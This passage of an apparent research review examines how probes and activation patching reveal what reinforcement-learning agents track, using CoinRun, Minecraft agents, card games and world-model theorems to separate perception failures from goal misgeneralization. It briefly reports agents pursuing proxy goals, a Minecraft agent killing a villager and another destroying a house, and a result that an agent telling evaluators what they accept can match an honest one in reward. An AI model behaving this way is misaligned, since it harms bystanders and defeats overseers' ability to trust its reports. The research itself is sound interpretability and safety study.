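| Type of machine | State not recovered | State recovered, low reward | State recovered, high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
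| 50 others | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The result held with another probe and with other data. A small neural network failed on 103 of the same 106 machines, and the linear probe failed on 93 of the permutation automata when it used data from random play instead of the agents' own play. However, Allchin deliberately oversampled the kinds of machine expected to be hard, so the table doesn't show how common the problem is. Agents failed to track the state of a machine that checks barcode digits, but none of the seven machines extracted from real records, such as loan applications and hospital bills, was a permutation automaton, and agents could learn them all.

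Agents rarely earned high reward when the state was not decodable. Only 2 of the 106 machines with a perception gap had a reward of 0.85 or more. Counting the 26 in the last column, 28 machines had high reward, and the state was decodable in 26 of them. On these machines, high reward was therefore good evidence that the agents tracked the state. But unlike CoinRun's training levels, randomly generated machines seldom offer a good shortcut.

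### Low reward with the state decoded

Low reward is less informative about what an agent has tracked. In nine tasks that Allchin designed or extracted from existing rules, the agents fell at least 25 per cent short of the best achievable reward. The probe's gain in these tasks ranged from 3 points, in the barcode task, to 65. In another task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, the agents earned 0.41 of the best achievable reward, but the probe gained 62 points.

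The second case is a planning gap, but its state depends only on the last four symbols. Many recurrent networks retain the last four symbols without having learned to, so decoding this state is weaker evidence of tracking than decoding a long count would be.

A planning gap also doesn't show that the agent ignores the state. The steering experiment described earlier used a task of this kind, where the sequence had to end in 101, and its results were mixed across five agents trained by reward alone. Some of these agents seem to use the state and still choose badly, much as Leela's network sometimes uses information about a winning line in chess and then plays another move.

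Allchin also gave a version of the task to a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the symbols presented as text. Five of six training runs came close to the best achievable reward, and four of those then collapsed to below random play. In one collapsed model, which earned 6 per cent of the best achievable reward, a linear probe still identified the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with at most 0.20 for guessing. But the probe accuracy was 0.87 before any training on reward, so the model's ability to encode the state didn't come from earning reward.

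### When the past does not settle the fact

Past observations often make some states more likely than others without settling which one is true. The ideal summary is then a *belief*, the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum is over the previous states s, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be on the left or right, and each hint is correct 80 per cent of the time. After one hint pointing left, the belief in left is 0.8. After a second, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

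The belief is enough for an agent to act optimally, so an agent trained on reward might be expected to learn it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found some support for this. They trained several kinds of recurrent network in a T-shaped maze, where a signal at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a 50-step corridor. Across networks and stages of training, reward correlated with the mutual information between the recurrent state and the belief, with a coefficient of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of this information earned the maximum reward.

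However, most of that information is about position rather than the treasure. The maze has 102 states, from 51 positions and two possible treasure locations. A perfect record of the state contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits, with 5.67 about position and only 1 about the treasure. A network could therefore have 5 bits of information and still not encode which way to turn. Measuring the treasure bit separately would have been more direct.

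In another test, Lambrechts and colleagues separated relevant from irrelevant facts by adding randomly drifting quantities that had no effect on reward. During training, the network's information about these quantities fell, while its information about the maze rose. But with four irrelevant quantities, the network still carried more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to carry. A hidden fact can therefore be decodable even if it is useless to the agent.

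*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that recurrent agents trained across many related tasks behaved almost exactly like agents that update their beliefs perfectly, and that the trained agents' internal states changed in approximately the same way.

But predicting reward well doesn't require a full belief. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes recurrent networks trained to predict reward in a simulated version of a mouse experiment. A drink follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, except on 10 per cent of trials, when no drink comes. The networks took no actions, so they resemble a critic more than a complete agent.

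A linear readout of the activations explained 41 per cent of the variance in the ideal belief before training and 67 per cent after, so well over half of the final score required no learning. Networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, although their activations matched the ideal belief much less closely. Hennig and colleagues could even predict reward and decode beliefs from networks with suitably scaled random weights, training only the readout.

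The trained networks differed more clearly from the untrained ones in how their activations changed over time. If no drink arrives, the ideal belief returns to "waiting for the next odour" after about 15 steps, but the activations of the best untrained networks took about 200 steps to settle. All the trained networks also took longer to settle after an odour than after a drink, as the ideal belief does, while the untrained ones showed no such difference on average. Measuring how activations change without new input can therefore reveal effects of training that don't show up in a probe's score.

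### When good performance requires a memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent must track certain facts to do well. Suppose an agent has to bet on left or right. After one history, left wins with probability 0.9, and after another, it wins with probability 0.1. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average. An agent that distinguishes them can win 90 per cent of the time. The first agent therefore loses 44 per cent of the achievable success (1 − 0.5/0.9). Any agent that loses less than this must have different memories after the two histories.

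In general, if the better bet wins with probability 0.5 + m and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its relative loss is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

A small average loss therefore limits how often the agent can make the wrong bet when the bets differ greatly. The proof applies only to distinctions that the tasks test, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states if its goals never depend on the difference. The two-unit networks are consistent with this, since they had to predict only one number and could do so without the whole belief. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the agent's memory.

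### Guessing hidden cards

Card games offer a practical test because a program can compare a probe's predictions with what a player could infer by counting cards. *IRumAI* (2026) describes an agent for Indian rummy, in which each player holds 13 cards. A linear probe on the agent's activations ranked the cards by how likely they were to be in the opponent's hand. On average, its top 13 contained 47.2 per cent of the opponent's cards, 9.9 percentage points more than a baseline that treated all unseen cards as equally likely.

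The paper concludes that the network has learned from what the opponent draws and discards. That is plausible, but the probe had an advantage over the baseline because it could learn which cards players tend to keep. This would improve its guesses even if the activations recorded only which cards the agent had seen. A probe trained on the full public record of draws and discards would be a fairer comparison.

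*SkyNet* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the activations of an ordinary agent for another card game predicted the sum of the opponent's face-down cards no better than guessing the average. Additional training objectives raised the r² to 0.168. The paper suggests that the ordinary agent discards the hidden information entirely. But if most of the variation in the sum can't be predicted from public information, a probe would get a low r² even on an ideal player. This problem doesn't arise with Allchin's machines because a perfect score is always possible.

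### Capture the flag and Dota 2

Two earlier studies decoded hidden facts from agents that played much richer games. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag from a first-person view, on a new map in each game. The agents won more often than strong human players. The researchers then used linear probes to test whether the agents' recurrent state encoded 40 yes-or-no facts at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 in the future. Examples include whether the agent had recently seen its teammate and whether it would soon be in the opponents' base.

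A probe on the main agent detected whether both flags were lying away from their bases with an AUC of 91 per cent. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random case where the fact is true higher than a random case where it is false, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The same probe on a weaker agent, trained only against itself, scored 70 per cent. That agent also had a simpler memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether design or training made the difference. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of the main agent, which is a better control for design.

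Jaderberg and colleagues don't report a probe on the screen image, which displays the status of the flags. One unit that tracked whether an opponent held a flag was sensitive to that display. Facts about the past, such as a recent sighting of a teammate, are better evidence of memory, and the main agent encoded these particularly well. The researchers attribute this knowledge purely to reinforcement learning, but the agents also had to predict upcoming rewards and learn to control changes in the image, which may have contributed.

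In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) studied the agent that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They trained small neural networks to predict coming events from the agent's recurrent state, such as which enemy building a player would help to destroy. The training target was 1 just before the event and shrank by a constant factor for each earlier step. In 1,000 games, predictions from later versions of the agent were more accurate and correct further in advance. Raiman and colleagues describe this as evidence that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

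The study compared the agent only with other versions of itself, so we don't know how much of this a probe could predict from the current observation alone. For example, an attack on a tower is easy to foresee if five players are already walking towards it. The networks also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and those predictions kept improving until the end of training. The agent doesn't plan the enemy's attacks, so its recurrent state must support forecasts as well as hold its own plans.

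In a match against the champions, the networks predicted an attack on a tower, then stopped predicting it when an opponent came to defend. The agent may have changed its plan, or its recurrent state may just have reflected that the attack was now less likely. One could help tell these apart by editing the recurrent state so that the networks predict an attack on a different tower, then watching where the players go. Raiman and colleagues did not edit the recurrent state.

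## Can decoding tell an agent that missed a fact from one that pursues something else?

The CoinRun agent may run past the coin because it doesn't detect it, doesn't use what it detects, prefers the right-hand end of the level or can't reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere. They count this as goal misgeneralization, so the term covers both an agent that misses the coin and one that prefers something else.

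### What each explanation predicts

The table has two cases for a network that misses the coin, because it might detect coins in some places but not others. "Baseline" is the same probe's score on an untrained network.

| Explanation | Probe for the moved coin | Editing the activations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network never detects coins | At baseline everywhere | There is no coin signal to edit | Same route whether the coin is visible or invisible |
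| It detects coins only in some places | High on collected levels, near baseline on skipped ones | Adding the missing signal sends the agent to the coin | Goes for coins in familiar places |
| It detects the coin, but the policy doesn't use this | High on both | Strengthening or erasing the signal changes nothing | Same route whether the coin is visible or invisible |
| The right-hand end attracts the agent more | High on both | A stronger coin signal, or a weaker signal for the end, brings more coins | Small detours for nearby coins |
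| The agent can't reach the coin | High on both | A stronger signal brings more failed attempts | Tries and fails, but collects easy coins |

The last three explanations predict the same probe scores, so only interventions and behaviour can separate them. Behaviour is most useful for the last one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their agents still performed well on levels where the true goal and the proxy agree, and scored highly on the proxy where the two conflict. Agents that pass both checks are not simply incompetent. But an agent that is good at running right can still be bad at climbing back to a ledge, so testing the moves needed to reach the coin is also useful.

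Armstrong and colleagues trained another agent that kept learning on levels with moved coins, where it received no reward. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the wall. So the coin was reachable, but the standard agent may never have learned how to reach it.

### The coin that never moved

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on CoinRun's original training levels to predict whether a coin is on screen. The coin is always next to the end wall, so the probe can be almost perfectly accurate by reading the network's response to the wall. On levels where the coin has been moved, such a probe would miss the coin and report one at the wall, so it would be wrong on every frame that shows only one of the two. This failure would show that the probe learned to detect the wall, but not whether the network has a separate signal for coins.

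Training the probe on levels with moved coins avoids this problem but creates another. The probe now learns from the labels to distinguish coins from walls, possibly by using colours and edges that the policy never uses to find coins. A high score could then reflect what the probe learned from the new levels rather than what the agent learned in training.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* measured a similar effect in networks trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained some networks only on sentences with a past-tense main verb, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes on new sentences in both tenses. For one network design, the probe identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network had trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

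Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When networks of the same design started with random vectors and trained on the ordinary data, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. CoinRun agents usually start with random weights, but their input is an image of the coin, and even random filters can preserve some of that image.

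Training can also make unused information harder to decode. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes image networks trained to classify one feature, such as shape, while an irrelevant one, such as texture, varied independently. The irrelevant feature was harder to decode from these networks than from untrained ones, but probes still predicted it better than chance. The coin, by contrast, always appeared where the reward was, so training might not suppress information about it in the same way.

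A better baseline would be a second agent trained on the same levels with the same reward, but with the coin never drawn. If a probe trained on moved coins did no better on the original agent than on this one, seeing coins in training would have added nothing that the probe can decode. A higher score on the original would show that seeing coins in training made them easier to decode, but not that the policy uses them.

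It would be useful to test the probe on an agent that does pursue moved coins. Shah and colleagues trained one by placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. If the probe failed on this agent too, its failure on the original agent would be little evidence that that agent had missed the coin's position.

### An invented example with 1,000 levels

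Suppose an agent plays 1,000 levels in which the coin has been moved. It collects the coin in 400 of them and skips it in 600. All the numbers in this example are invented. From each level, the researchers take a random frame that shows the coin before the agent has reached or passed it. A probe trained on other levels predicts whether the coin is above or below the agent. In both groups, the coin is above the agent in half the frames and below it in the other half, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

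| Possible result | Collected levels | Skipped levels |
|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | 94% (376 of 400) | 93% (558 of 600) |
| Different accuracy | 94% (376 of 400) | 55% (330 of 600) |

The gap between 94 and 93 per cent is smaller than its standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the coin's position is about as easy to decode when the agent skips the coin as when it collects it. This is evidence against the idea that the agent skips coins because the network loses their position before this layer. It doesn't show that the agent registered the coin, since the twin agent might give the same scores. It also doesn't show whether the agent ignores coins, prefers the wall or can't reach the ledge.

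The gap between 94 and 55 per cent may mean that the agent skipped coins because it missed them, but it could also reflect other differences between the two groups of levels.

Distance alone could produce these scores. Suppose the probe is right 96 per cent of the time when the coin is near and 50 per cent when it is far, whether or not the agent goes on to collect it. If 383 of the 400 collected coins were near, but only 65 of the 600 skipped ones, the overall scores would be 94 and 55 per cent. The agent might have skipped the far coins because they were hard to reach, and might have detected them a few frames later. Comparing collected and skipped coins at the same distance would control for this. The control matters in practice because Mini and colleagues found that distance affects whether their maze agent goes for the cheese.

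Another possibility is that an enemy or a crate hides the coin in many skipped levels, in which case the frame may not show its position. Training an image classifier on the same frames would help to check this. If it also scores about 55 per cent, the problem may lie in the frames rather than in the agent's network.

The probe may fail. If most of its training examples had coins on the ground, it may do badly with coins on ledges, even if the network encodes coins in both places. The researchers should train it on enough examples of each kind, and try other layers and a nonlinear probe.

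The agent could also have collected most of the 400 coins by accident, in which case the comparison is mainly between coins that lay in its path and coins that didn't. A more informative test would replay each level with the coin invisible and compare levels where this changes the agent's route with levels where it doesn't.

### Moving the coin signal between levels

The next step is to patch coin activations from levels where the agent collected the coin into levels where it skipped the coin. The source levels should be ones where hiding the coin changes the agent's route, because in other levels the coin signal may have had no effect. In a convolutional layer, the researchers would also have to shift the activations to line up with the coin in the skipped level. Otherwise, the patch would indicate a coin in the wrong place.

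Suppose the agent now goes for the coin. If the probe had scored 94 and 55 per cent, this would be good evidence that the agent had skipped the coin because it missed it, since the later layers respond to the signal when they receive it and the agent can reach the coin. If the probe had scored 94 and 93 per cent, the coin was already decodable in the skipped levels, so the change in behaviour would need another explanation. The patch may have supplied a stronger signal, which would suggest that the coin normally attracts the agent too weakly. It may also have carried other information, such as that the path ahead is safe.

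Patching the same activations from a level without a coin would help rule out a general disturbance. A further test would be to place the coin signal on an empty ledge, since an agent that uses the signal should go there.

If the agent still runs past the coin after the patch, that would be evidence against the idea that it skipped the coin only because it missed it. But the patch might have been in the wrong layer, or other activations might still have indicated that there was no coin. Researchers could test this by removing the coin signal in levels where the agent normally collects the coin. If it then skips those coins, the edited activations do affect its choices, and the failed patch is stronger evidence. Researchers should also check whether the patched agent starts jumping at a ledge it can't reach, which would show that it is trying to get the coin but lacks the skill.

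### A language model's mistaken moves

Arghal and colleagues decoded a map of a grid from a language model's activations and compared it with the model's moves through the grid. The map placed the agent and the goal in the squares the probe rated most likely. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

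The reverse comparison makes this less convincing. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 per cent were right on the real map in 7×7 grids, and 61.1 per cent in 15×15 grids. Combining these figures with the overall error rates gives the share of moves that were right on only one of the two maps.

| Grid size | Right only on the real grid | Right only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
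| 7×7 | About 8.6% of moves | About 1.3% of moves |
| 15×15 | About 13% of moves | About 13% of moves |

If the model used the decoded map to choose its moves, they should mostly fit that map where it differs from the real grid. They fitted the real grid at least as often, so many of the map's errors probably come from the probe rather than the model. Some moves that are wrong on the real grid would also be right by chance on any slightly different map. Scoring the moves against maps decoded from other grids would show how many.

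The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, but the results were inconclusive. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while patching all layers always did. But patching every layer at the part of the prompt that describes the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so it shows little about where the model stores the goal's location.

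The same model also seems to pursue objects other than the goal. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Researchers who checked only whether non-optimal moves fit a mistaken map would miss this explanation.

### A villager under the leaves

A Minecraft agent killed a villager, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied this agent, a network called VPT with 250 million parameters, in *Interpretability in Action*. VPT first learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video and was then trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. At the start of an episode, it goes to the nearest tree and chops four logs.

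The researchers put a villager in brown clothes where a tree's trunk would be, with leaves and logs overhead, and kept the villager still with invisible blocks. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, the agent killed the villager, which takes about 20 punches. When villagers under leaves could move freely, the agent sometimes attacked them, but they quickly ran away and it stopped pursuing them. We would expect this behaviour from an agent looking for wood rather than one trying to harm villagers.

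The activations offer some evidence that the agent failed to distinguish the villager from the tree. The researchers combined many channels in the fifth convolutional layer into three components and displayed them as colours, and the resulting image showed no clear boundary between the two. But combining the channels may have hidden a difference, and the researchers didn't train a probe to distinguish villagers from tree trunks.

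Other results suggest that the network doesn't respond identically to the villager and a real tree. With a real tree directly ahead, the probability of an attack is often above 99.99 per cent. In a preliminary trial, the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99 per cent. The agent still chopped a tree but left the villager alone, so the probability of attacking the villager was probably lower. With this block in place, the agent also couldn't complete its task, because it got stuck trying to dig.

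The agent may instead have been trying to get the logs above the villager all along, with the villager in the way. In one recorded episode, it punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs. A perceptual mistake still seems more likely, given how the agent normally approaches trees, but the evidence comes from a single trained network.

Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, although they say the agent mistook the villager for a trunk. If it did, it was still pursuing wood, and learning to recognize villagers might stop the attacks without changing its goal, but this would not help if the agent recognized the villager and attacked anyway. A probe trained on villagers and trunks, both with and without leaves, could help separate these cases. If the probe outputs "trunk" when the agent attacks and "villager" when it doesn't, researchers could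 patch in activations from a scene with a villager in an open field and see whether the attack stops.

The same question arises for STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions. When told to chop trees in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. The agent may have mistaken the house for a tree, or it may have learned to seek out anything made of wood.

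### Do perception and goals separate at all?

These tests assume that the information an agent's network encodes about its environment is separate from what the agent pursues. That assumption is disputable when training on reward changes every layer of the network at once.

Decoding may not be able to distinguish an agent that missed a fact from one that pursues something else, because a network trained end to end may learn features only because they help it get reward. On CoinRun's training levels, the coin, the wall and the coming reward always appeared together. The network could therefore have learned one signal that means roughly "go there", with no neutral coin signal that later layers could assign a value to or leave unused. There would then be no definite answer to whether the agent missed the coin or preferred the wall. The coin detector found in an earlier CoinRun network may have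 been a signal of this kind, since it no longer stood out when the coins moved.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. In a maze with a single goal that gives a reward of 1, the best achievable value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, every square three steps away has a value of 0.729. An agent that has learned only these values doesn't need to distinguish between those squares, so different models of the maze can fit the same values equally well.

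The case for separation is that training on many goals can force a network to learn facts that don't depend on any one of them. For each goal g, an agent's estimate of future reward should satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, r the reward and V the value of the next state. The sum is over possible next states. P, which describes how the environment works, is the same for every goal. Two squares that are equally far from one goal may be at different distances from another, so each new goal narrows down P.

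Letcher and colleagues used this equation to infer P from agents' value estimates. They recovered it almost perfectly from agents with a single goal in a predictable four-room maze, but needed 20 goals when the maze contained random teleports. With four position goals for a simulated robot arm, they recovered a model that also described the arm's velocity accurately. A policy trained entirely inside that model did nearly as well as possible on velocity goals. In another task, agents trained on position and agents trained on velocity gave nearly identical models. This is good evidence that agents with very different goals can learn the same facts.

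Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that can pursue long sequences of goals. If such an agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ of the best possible on every goal with up to n steps, its choices determine the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When a transition has probability 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. The researchers also prove that no such conclusion follows for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully. It concerns what the policy implies and does not establish whether a probe can read that information.

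Neither result settles the CoinRun case, because that agent trained on one goal and receives no instruction to pursue another. Both methods also require knowing the agent's goal to recover its model of the world. Richens and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a goal from behaviour and a known model. Behaviour alone leaves both the goal and the model uncertain, so someone who assumes that the CoinRun agent pursues coins may wrongly conclude that it can't detect them. A probe can provide separate evidence about what the agent detected.

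*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) argues that an agent trained only on reward in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, also formed a world model. The researchers changed only one thing in a scene and measured how the predicted reward changed. This method shows which facts affect the prediction, but it can't distinguish an object that the network detects but assigns no value from one it never detected.

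In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's beliefs as separate from its training objective. They show that an agent that reports its beliefs and one that says whatever its evaluators would accept can earn the same reward throughout training, even if the feedback is always correct, so no training method that relies only on behaviour can be certain to produce the honest agent. The proof doesn't rule out methods that examine activations, but the coin example shows that those methods also need situations where the two possibilities differ.

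Whether decoding can tell these two kinds of agent apart therefore seems to depend on how the agent was trained. During training, the maze agent found its cheese in different places within a small area, and its network tracks cheese that the agent doesn't pursue. The agents in *When Does Reward Teach State?* could sometimes encode a hidden state and still earn little reward.

One test of the CoinRun agent, which never saw the coin away from the wall in training, would be to freeze its early layers and retrain only the later ones to avoid coins. If the agent quickly learns to avoid coins wherever they are, the early layers must carry information about coins that can be used either to seek or to avoid them. The twin agent that never saw a coin should be retrained the same way, because even its early layers might preserve enough of the image for the later ones to learn to avoid coins.
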